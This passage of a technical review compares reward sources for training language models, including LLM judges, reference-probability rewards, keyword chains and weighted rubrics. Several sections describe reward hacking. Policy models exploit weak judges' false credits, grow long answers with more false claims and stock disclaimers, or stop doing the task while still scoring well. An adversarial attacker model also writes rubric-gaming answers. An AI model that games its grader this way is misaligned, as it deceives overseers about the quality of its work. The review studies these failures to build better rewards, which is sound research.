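The judge beat both the scalar reward models and the rule-based checker, but the setup accounts for part of these gains. The checker had to grade kinds of answers it handles badly. On problems with answers it could compare, training with it reached 39.6%, against 40.9% for a trained judge that also had the reference answers. The scalar reward models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the best judge had 32 billion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge also wrote reasons but did no better than the best scalar models, so writing reasons evidently isn't enough if the judge can't follow the mathematics.

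The choice of training outputs mattered more clearly. Judges trained on answers from a model weaker or stronger than the policy model improved on their own validation data, but as rewards they did slightly worse than the untrained judge. A judge probably has to learn the mistakes that the policy model makes. Training also barely changed the accuracy of a judge as small as the policy model (56.6% to 56.9%), while it raised the larger judge's accuracy from 70.3% to 81.1%.

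The largest gap in this evidence for the payments architecture is that Whitehouse and colleagues tested the trained judge only on mathematics and physics. In the chat experiments, the untrained pairwise judge beat Skywork-Reward-V2 on all three measures, but Athene did slightly better on creative writing. Training a judge for architecture would require labels for thousands of designs. A stronger model could supply them, but they would be that model's judgments, with no correct answers to check them against. Cost is another obstacle, since training the 32-billion-parameter judges took 128 high-end GPUs.

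### The probability of a reference answer

Some methods need neither a judge nor a separate reward model, only a reference answer for each prompt. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced one called VeriFree. The policy model writes its reasoning, a program adds the reference answer after it, and the reward is the probability that the policy model assigns to that answer:

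R = π(y* | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, z is the reasoning and y* is the reference. Suppose only one answer string is correct, and the policy model would write it 30% of the time after some reasoning z. A rule-based checker would then give an average reward of 0.3, the same as the probability of that answer. VeriFree computes this probability directly instead of sampling an answer, so its updates are less noisy. This takes only one extra pass through the policy model.

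Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions with answers shorter than seven tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. Accuracy reached 65.9% when training instead used a separate model to compare each answer with the reference.

The length limit matters because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.26 and a 300-token answer about 10⁻²⁹. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product with the mean. It compares the token probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) with (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), which differ only in one unlikely token. The second product is five times the first, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55.

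Some references are easy to predict even without reasoning. RLPR therefore computes the mean probability r′ of the reference with no reasoning before it, and rewards only the improvement, r − r′, limited to between 0 and 1. On seven benchmarks of questions with known answers, RLPR averaged 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based checker and 49.4% for VeriFree. When Yu and colleagues used the product of the probabilities instead of their mean, accuracy on one science benchmark fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

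Design documents and draft laws are much longer than the answers in these tests. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) included long answers such as proofs. On these, the plain probability was too small to teach the model anything. Its logarithm did provide a usable reward, because it adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities and so doesn't shrink toward zero. But the result only matched supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the reference directly. The policy model's written reasoning also became and stayed very short, and attempts to preserve longer reasoning hurt performance.

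### Giving more weight to the tokens that depend on reasoning

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Direct Reasoning Optimization* that the signal is weak because most tokens in a long reference are equally predictable whatever the reasoning was, so they drown out the few that depend on it. Suppose a reference architecture contains the sentence "Each payment request carries an idempotency key" (a label that lets the card gateway recognize repeats). Once the policy model has read "Each payment request carries an", the probability it gives "idempotency" depends a lot on whether its reasoning covered the risk of charging twice. The probability of "payment request" may hardly depend on it. Xu and colleagues estimate that typically only 2% to 3% of reference tokens reflect the reasoning in this way.

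Their reward gives those tokens more weight:

r_i = Σ_j w_j · clip(p_ij), where w_j = e^(ωσ_j) / Σ_k e^(ωσ_k)

The term p_ij is the probability of reference token j after the reasoning in draft i. The standard deviation σ_j measures how much this probability varies across the group of drafts, and ω controls how strongly tokens with more variation count. Clipping limits the influence of tokens that are almost certain or almost impossible.

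Xu and colleagues tested several rewards on revising scientific paragraphs and answering medical questions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against the untrained one, so 50 means no improvement.

| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference | 40.8 | 46.7 |
| Mean log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 |
| Mean probability (as in RLPR) | 54.3 | 52.3 |
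| Rubric scored by a judge | 55.9 | 53.4 |
| Weighted probability | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Weighted probability with gates and filtering | 63.7 | 57.6 |

The weighting helped, but the gates and filtering added a larger gain on paragraph revision. The filtering drops prompts on which the reasoning barely affects the reference's probability. The gates address a serious flaw in the reward, which scores the reference after the policy model's reasoning and does not depend on the revision the model writes. Without gates, the trained model sometimes stopped revising the paragraph and still received high rewards. With gates, the update skips a whole group of answers if they fail basic yes-or-no criteria.

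These results look better than those of Kwiatkowski and colleagues partly because the two papers used different measures. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well the trained model predicted the reference, which is what supervised fine-tuning optimizes. Xu and colleagues compared output quality and found that supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at paragraph revision.

### A reward chain of keywords and style checks

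*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes RLVRR, a method that scores the policy model's actual output. Before training, a language model lists the key points of each reference answer and extracts short keywords for each point. It also writes small programs that check style, such as length and formatting. During training, the reward is the average of a content score and a style score, and no model has to judge the output.

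For each key point, a program lists the keywords in the reference and in the draft, in order of appearance. The content score for that point is the length of the longest sequence that both lists contain in the same order, divided by the length of the longer list. Suppose the reference's recovery section has the keywords "standby site", "replay" and "idempotency key". A draft scores 2/3 if it has only the last two, or if it has all three but puts "idempotency key" first. Repeating keywords doesn't help, because it makes the draft's list longer.

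Computing the rewards added only 0.71% to the cost of training with random rewards. Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts with references written by GPT-4o-mini and compared several sources of reward on five open-ended benchmarks:

| Training method | Average, 3-billion-parameter model | Average, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
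| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric scored by a judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Scalar reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Reward chain | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The reward chain scored highest, but it beat fine-tuning on ten times as many examples by only about one point. Its lead over the scalar reward model came mostly from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether answers obey explicit instructions. On the smaller model, that lead was 4.9 points on IFEval and 3.6 on FollowBench, but only 1.3 on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. Checks on length and format especially help with following instructions, so the result is weaker evidence that the content improved.

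Keyword matching can also easily give false credit. A payments draft stating that the system needs no standby site, replay or idempotency key would get full marks for recovery because it mentions all three.

### When many answers are good

The argument for VeriFree assumes there is one correct answer. Zhou and colleagues checked how much this matters by training with several equivalent forms of each answer, such as 8/5 and 1.6, and found only a slight improvement. But equivalent ways to write a number are much more alike than two payments architectures are.

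Suppose the reference design waits for a second data center to confirm every payment. Another good design might reply to the customer at once and settle any differences afterward. Reasoning that leads to this alternative makes the reference text less probable, so it gets a lower reward than mediocre reasoning that leads to the reference design. The policy model learns to imitate one author's choice, as it would with R2ABench's reference diagrams. The same happens with value judgments. If a reference rental rule caps rentals at 60 nights a year, reasoning that leads to a cap of 90 loses reward even if the council would have preferred 90.

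A weaker reference reduces the gain but doesn't necessarily remove it. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human references with ones written by a language model, the win rate on paragraph revision fell from 63.7% to 57.4%. But a paragraph revision leaves much less room for choice than a whole system design.

Using several references helps somewhat. Jiang and colleagues use three, and score each key point against the reference that the draft matches best on that point. A draft can therefore take its storage from one design and its recovery plan from another and get full marks on both, even if the two don't work together. Scoring the whole draft against the one reference it matches best would avoid this, but it still wouldn't credit a good design that none of the references contain.

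### Turning the task into a multiple-choice question

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces scoring open-ended answers with a multiple-choice question. The policy model sees a prompt with two existing answers in random order and is asked which is better. A rule-based checker can grade its choice, giving a reward of 1 if it picks the answer the dataset marks as preferred and 0 otherwise.

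The data are about 20,000 pairs from public preference datasets, the same kind of data that a scalar reward model needs. The labels used as correct answers therefore reflect the labelers' preferences and mistakes. A model that guesses also earns the reward half the time.

This training exercises judgment and leaves writing untrained. When Zhang and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions alone, the policy model's responses became very short. They fixed this by adding ordinary prompts scored by a scalar reward model:

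objective = multiple-choice reward + 0.1 × reward-model score

With this mixture, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 3.29 points higher on seven open-ended benchmarks than with the reward model alone, and an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.6 points higher. The comparisons used the same number of training samples and the same compute, about 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Practice at recognizing good answers seems to help a model write them, but the method still needs a reward model to keep the trained model writing answers at all. Picking the better of two finished payments designs also gives the model no practice in creating a design that fits a budget.

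### Matching the sources to the two examples

A judge is the best starting point for most of the judged requirements in the two examples, because few companies or cities have thousands of labeled drafts and no single reference covers all the good answers. Pairwise comparison suits questions of degree, and pointwise judging suits yes-or-no questions. The other sources are useful for narrower parts of the work.

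| Source of the score | Payments architecture | Short-term rental rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Clarity of the explanation, if engineers have compared many pairs | Readability; a poor choice for the night cap, because it would hide a disagreement over values |
| Pointwise judge | Whether the cost list leaves out a major expense | Whether a cited statute gives the city the power it uses, with the statute's text in the prompt |
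| Pairwise judge | Which recovery plan is sounder, among drafts that pass the gates | Which definition of "primary residence" is harder to evade |
| Probability of a reference | A part with one accepted form, such as the company's standard retry procedure | A clause the city always words the same way, such as the notice of appeal |
| Reward chain | Whether the draft covers the required topics, with a judge to check what it says about them | Whether the draft covers registration, penalties and appeals, with the same check |
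| Multiple-choice questions | Practice in spotting double charges, using pairs of designs from past reviews | Practice in spotting loopholes, using older rules and the amendments that closed them |

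## Writing the criteria and turning them into a score

A judge that gives a payments architecture one overall grade has to decide what matters and how much. With a rubric, the developer makes those choices in advance, and anyone can read them and object. The policy model is also trained to satisfy the rubric, so omitting a requirement or wording it loosely can lower the quality of the model's work.

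### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, classify rubrics by how finely they divide quality. An analytic rubric scores several broad dimensions, such as completeness and clarity. An atomic rubric lists yes-or-no statements, so the judge only has to decide whether each one is true of the draft. Most of the training methods below use yes-or-no criteria.

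According to *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a useful criterion checks one thing, contains the facts needed to grade it, and doesn't overlap with other criteria. A judge can't apply "The dependencies fit the latency budget" unless it is given the budget of 300 milliseconds. If one criterion rewards a recovery plan and another rewards explaining what happens when a data center fails, the same paragraph earns points twice.

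Experts can write rubrics, but writing them for thousands of prompts would take a long time. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write them instead, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a model turned a reference answer into a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. It labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid), and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

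Such criteria are more flexible than the reference-based rewards in the previous section because an answer can meet them without resembling the reference. But if the rubric writer copies the reference's design choices into the criteria, good answers that make different choices still lose points.

### From verdicts to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the company Scale AI, give a formula that combines the judge's verdicts on the criteria:

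R = [ Σ_{w_k > 0} w_k · g_k + Σ_{w_k < 0} |w_k| · (1 − g_k) ] / Σ_k |w_k|

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the draft and 0 otherwise. A positive weight is for something the draft should have, and a negative weight is for something it should avoid. The draft earns points for each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids. Dividing by the total weight puts the score between 0 and 1.

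Suppose the payments rubric has four criteria, and a draft fails only the one on latency. The draft's latency budget adds up to 220 milliseconds, but it leaves out an outside identity service that the fraud check calls. With that service included, the total exceeds 300 milliseconds.

| Criterion | Weight | Points earned | Points with one false credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recovery plan is sound | 5 | 5 | 5 |
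| All dependencies fit the latency budget | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The draft explains why it rejected an alternative | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The design includes a needless component | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 17 | 12 | 17 |

The positive weights add up to 13. The draft loses 5 of these points and earns 4 for avoiding the needless component, so it has 13 − 5 + 4 = 12 of 17 points, or 0.71. If the judge finds a section on latency with a total below 300 and marks the criterion as met, the score rises to 1.00. Another draft in the group that does fit the latency budget but never discusses an alternative would score 14 of 17, or 0.82. The false credit therefore ranks the slower design above this draft, and training favors the wrong one.

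Several of the methods below subtract the weights of negative criteria that hold, then divide by the positive weights alone. The example draft would then score 8/13, or 0.62. An empty document would score 0, whereas the first formula gives it 4/17 because it contains nothing needless. The choice of formula matters little in GRPO training, because the two scores for drafts that answer the same prompt differ only by a shift and a rescaling, and GRPO's advantage calculation cancels both.

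*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that any weighted sum lets a draft make up for a serious failure with easier points. For example, one medical rubric from Gunjal and colleagues grades answers about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. An answer that recommends all 780 could still earn 2.0 of 5.3 points, or 0.38, for applying the formula, using the patient's data and recognizing that the acidosis is severe.

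As a remedy, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes grouping criteria so that they earn points only if all of them hold. A payments draft that gets recovery and latency right but includes a needless component and no rejected alternative earns 10 of 17 points (0.59), fewer than the draft that is too slow (0.71). If recovery and latency form one group worth 10 points, the draft that is too slow falls to 7 of 17 (0.41), and the order reverses. However, a draft then gets no points for solving only one of the two problems, which weakens the training signal while the policy model rarely solves both.

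For the rental rule, the council should set the weights. If closing loopholes is worth 5 points and protecting residents who rent out a spare room is worth 3, training favors strict drafts, and swapping the weights makes it favor lenient ones.

### What training with rubrics gains

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics make better rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and having the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, score answers in several ways. In the simplest version, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In explicit aggregation, it graded each criterion and a program computed the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, it received the whole rubric with importance labels and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

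Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Its relative gain over direct ratings was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Using the same general criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing rubrics for each prompt.

Explicit aggregation lets a developer see which criterion raised a draft's score and check that verdict, a practical advantage that these scores don't measure. With implicit aggregation, the judge combines the criteria itself, so a wrongly credited criterion is harder to find.

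A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, with implicit aggregation for all the rubrics:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0 |
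| Rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for about two-thirds of the gain from the first row to the last. Turning that reference into a rubric adds another 4.2 points. Rubrics that a model wrote from references did about as well as those the doctors wrote, which suggests that experts may be able to provide good answers and let a model write the criteria.

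The weights mattered little. In a related test, the score was 37.2 with the full rubrics, 38.8 without the importance labels, and 34.9 with only the essential criteria. A broad list of criteria seems to have helped more than precise weights, although the differences are small.

The study's main weakness is that GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench evaluation. If the policy model had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, its HealthBench score would have risen too. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond does not have this problem because that benchmark's questions have fixed answers.

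### How false credits accumulate

Mahmoud and colleagues used different judges for the training score and the reference score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The training score came from either GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger but more expensive one. The reference score came from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

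Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority:

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | False credits, medicine | Agreement, science | False credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

This table reports false credits as a share of all verdicts. Most verdicts stay the same from one stage of training to the next, and what the policy model learns depends on the ones that change. Suppose a rubric set has 100 criteria, and after some training the judge credits 13 that it didn't credit before. If 5 of those 13 are mistakes, new false credits are only 5% of all verdicts but 38% of the apparent progress.

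Mahmoud and colleagues measured that second share. Every 25 training steps, they had the policy model answer 300 test prompts and found the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't at the previous check. They counted a new credit as false only if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted each credit by its criterion's weight. Under the weak judge, the false share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

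A rising share doesn't have to mean that the policy model is finding more mistakes to exploit. It also rises when real improvements run out, and the panel's scores suggest that this was part of the story. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference score climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training score kept climbing. So the policy model did learn something useful, and a developer who followed only the training score would not have noticed when it stopped. (The study also proposes a warning signal that needs no panel, the self-internalization gap, which it computes from the policy model's own probabilities.)

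HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, followed the same pattern. They rose from 21.4 to 29.3 and then fell to 27.7 with the weak judge, but reached 31.6 with the strong one. The problem persisted when the researchers repeated the medical run with larger policy models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The false share again began near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the panel members and other judges against human experts, on a different set of medical and science answers. They scored each model's agreement with the experts from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, matching the panel, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. The judges differ much less in their agreement with the experts than in their agreement with the panel. Strong models may share some mistakes,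 and the panel would then approve some of the credit that GPT-OSS-120B gives wrongly.

### Three ways a judge gives false credit

The researchers collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and had language models classify the cause of each. The cases fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply these groups to the payments architecture and the rental rule.

| Error | Share | Example |
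|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a second data center and a procedure for switching to it, but the draft has only the data center |
| The judge treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the rule to name who enforces it. The draft sets fines, and the judge infers that city inspectors will collect them |
| The judge accepts a related topic or idea in place of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires every dependency to fit the latency budget, and the draft discusses latency but omits the identity service |

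The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training or between subjects.

The most common mistake, which caused a third of all false credits, was to accept a draft that contained only one of two required elements. The grading instructions already told the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so repeating this more firmly seems unlikely to help. Splitting the criterion would let the judge check each element separately, and a program could still require both before awarding the points. To prevent credit for facts that are only implied, the criterion can require the draft to state them explicitly. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test either change.

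### A correct grade on an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse work. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

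The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model covered more ground, but its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

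The graders without a rubric still had instructions, which may have widened the gap. They were to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they penalize the kind of answer the training had produced. No doctors or patients compared the answers, so the 78.4% depends on both the panel and its instructions.

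The stronger judge reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. (GPT-5.4 alone probably gave these ratings, which would explain why they differ slightly from the table.) In science, the decline was 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the remaining decline probably comes from what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers,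 which are easy to add to any medical answer.

A rubric writer can easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but an answer can mislead, ramble or exaggerate in so many ways that the rubric will usually cover few of them. The policy model can then raise its score by adding material that looks relevant, and it loses little when some of that material is wrong.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. When answers to the same prompt met more inclusion criteria, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Meeting more avoidance criteria had no such link with length. The share of claims that were false hardly changed as answers met more inclusion criteria, which suggests that they contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. But nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric, so the imbalance is only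 a plausible cause, and other features of the training could have produced the same long answers.

### Adding penalties

The obvious response is to add negative criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues used only positive weights in their training data, so their study couldn't test how well negative criteria work. The closest evidence comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics and got the same HealthBench score, 37.2.

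That result is stronger evidence against the pitfalls they used than against the idea. A model wrote them before training, from the prompt and a reference answer, so it had to predict which mistakes the policy model would make. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that these pitfalls were too general to penalize much. For the payments architecture, "avoids unnecessary complexity" is similarly general. "Adds a message queue that no requirement calls for" is more useful, but a developer would think of it only after reading a few drafts that add one.

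Negative criteria are also harder to grade. A judge can confirm that a draft has a recovery plan by finding one passage, but to confirm that it has no needless component, the judge must compare every component with the requirements. A judge that overlooks a needless component awards the points by default. The wording can also cause mistakes, since marking a negative criterion "met" means the draft has the flaw. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this by phrasing pitfalls as things the answer avoids, which gives them a positive weight.

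### Criteria that change during training

Criteria become less useful as the policy model improves. If all eight drafts in a group contain a recovery plan, the criterion that requires one adds the same points to every score and has no effect on the update. The drafts may still differ in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Several methods therefore add new criteria during training.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) added criteria throughout the training of an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model searched for material on each prompt and wrote a permanent set of criteria from what it found. At every training step, the same language model read the policy model's latest answers and proposed positive criteria for strengths or new information that the rubric had missed, and negative criteria for bad habits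 that the answers shared, such as copying passages word for word to score well on citations.

To keep the list short, a simple rule drops every added criterion on which all the drafts receive the same grade, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their grades, and keeps the highest-ranked. With yes-or-no verdicts, a criterion that four of eight drafts meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that a single draft meets has 0.33. The rule therefore favors criteria that divide the group evenly, whether or not the difference is important. The permanent criteria limit this problem because they keep basic requirements in force even when every draft meets them.

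The model's average on four benchmarks of long answers rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during reinforcement learning, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. Changing the rubric accounts for only a small part of this gain. When Shao and colleagues trained with the permanent criteria alone, the average was at most about 2 points lower, though the gap widened as training went on. A higher training score also didn't always mean better benchmark results, so the changing criteria did not remove the need for a reference score.

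*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer along with the policy model. Both use the same language model, each with its own set of added weights. At each step, the policy model writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a judge grades every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score over all the rubrics. The rubric writer earns a reward for rubrics that distinguish between the answers, cover different aspects of quality, stay close to an existing expert rubric, and help the policy model revise its answers to score higher on that expert rubric.

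Ding and colleagues trained on HealthBench and tested on its hardest 1,000 cases and three other benchmarks. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
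| EvoRubrics without expert rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Training with fixed rubrics raised the model's score on the benchmark the rubrics came from and lowered its scores on the other three. EvoRubrics avoided most of that damage, but only when expert rubrics anchored it. Without them, the policy model still did well on HealthBench, but its other three scores fell below those of the untrained model, apparently because the rubric writer and the policy model had converged on a narrow standard for a good answer.

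These results come from one run per method. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gains could reflect its mistakes. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the lead over fixed rubrics on HealthBench Hard was smaller, 42.3 against 38.3.

Another approach is to write new criteria for each group of answers. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) does this because training depends on gaps between scores. If an update moves a small amount of probability ε from answer j to answer i, the expected score changes by ε(E_i − E_j), where E is the score. When the answers are all similar, a rubric written from the prompt alone may give them all the same score, so DynamicRubric's rubric writer reads the answers before it writes the criteria.

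The rubric writer's own reward has two parts. The first is the average of v(1 − v) over its criteria, weighted by importance, where v is the share of answers that meet a criterion. This is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers meet the criterion, and zero when all or none do. This part doesn't depend on whether the criteria favor better answers, since reversing every verdict would reverse the ranking of the answers but leave the value unchanged. For the second part, the judge applies the new criteria to another set of answers to the same prompt, whose ranking is already known, and the reward is higher when the scores reproduce that ranking.

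An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, up from 38.5%. It reached 58.5% when trained with fixed rubrics that a 235-billion-parameter model had written from the prompts. Tencent has since deployed a model trained with DynamicRubric for all AI answers in WeChat Search, after tests in which people searched more and stayed longer. It hasn't published the figures, and higher usage isn't quite the same as better answers.

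The comparison with fixed rubrics also tests more than timing, because DynamicRubric learned from tens of thousands of comparisons implicit in its ranked answers and the fixed rubrics didn't. The method adds calls to the rubric writer and the judge at every step, and the judge never improves. A new criterion can capture a difference between two payments designs, but it doesn't help if the judge can't tell which design meets it.

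Criteria can also change without anyone writing new ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each training step on a random subset of a fixed rubric.

### Attacking a rubric before training

The methods above add a criterion against a bad habit only after the policy model has shown it. Yang and colleagues look for weaknesses first with RubricArmor, which has a language model play a policy model that tries to score highly without doing the work.

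In each round, the attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer full marks and a separate model confirms the defect. A repair model then rewrites the rubric. The method accepts the new version only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are still there. This continues for up to seven rounds, or until several rounds in a row bring no change.

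Suppose the payments rubric contains the criterion "describes how the system recovers after losing a data center". The attacker writes a plan in which the second site takes over and resends every unfinished payment. The plan meets the criterion, but the gateway will charge some customers twice. The repaired criterion might require the draft to explain how the gateway recognizes a payment it has already processed.

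Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. After attack and repair, this rose to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

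The attacker had to write out the bad answer for the attack to help much. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than without any attack. Asking a model to criticize its own rubric takes much less compute, but the model may point out defects that the rubric would have caught anyway.

The gains in training were smaller. Yang and colleagues trained three policy models on 2,000 prompts and evaluated each on five measures. RubricArmor did best in 13 of the 15 cases, often narrowly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with the directly written rubrics, 32.4% with the best competing method and 33.6% with RubricArmor.

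Its lead held after corrections for length and formatting, which Yang and colleagues take as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they didn't count false credits during training, so we don't know how many exploits the repaired rubrics prevented. Each rubric also takes many model calls to build. If the model that confirms defects is wrong, the repair can add a criterion that penalizes good answers. For the rental rule, a city lawyer could confirm defects in the few rubrics the council needs, and would recognize loopholes that a language model might not try.

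## How reward models reason wrongly, and how to test them

Suppose a judge compares two payments architectures. Draft A counts every outside service in its latency budget, while draft B leaves out the identity service that its fraud check calls. The judge correctly prefers A, but its rationale cites A's clear headings and never mentions latency. The bad reason does no harm here, but in the next pair, the draft with clear headings may be the one that leaves out a service, and the judge will choose the worse one.

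The three kinds of rubric-grading error in the previous section all produce a wrong verdict, so comparing verdicts with an expert's can expose them. But a correct verdict with a bad reason passes that comparison, so someone has to read the rationale and check it against the drafts to find the flaw.

### Why training on verdicts allows bad reasons

Developers often train judges as Whitehouse and colleagues did, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, express the consequence as a formula:

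expected reward = π(v* | ξ)

Here ξ is the comparison and v* is the correct verdict, so the expected reward is the probability that the judge picks the right winner. The reward doesn't score the rationale, so a judge that checks every claim and one that counts headings get the same expected reward if they are right equally often.

Suppose a judge being trained with GRPO writes eight rationales for drafts A and B. All eight prefer A, but only two mention the missing service. All eight earn a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't favor the two careful rationales. When the verdicts in a group differ, careful checking gains an advantage only if it leads to the right answer more often than the shortcut does. If the better drafts in the training data usually have clearer headings too, the difference in accuracy may be small.

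### Comparing a judge's reasons with an expert's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how often judges give the same reasons as people. The researchers used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts compared two responses to a prompt and explained their choice. They sampled 250 comparisons from each of its four areas (general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks). GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, leaving out repetitions and general remarks such as "B is better". The researchers checked 93 of the results by hand and kept only comparisons with three to seven points.

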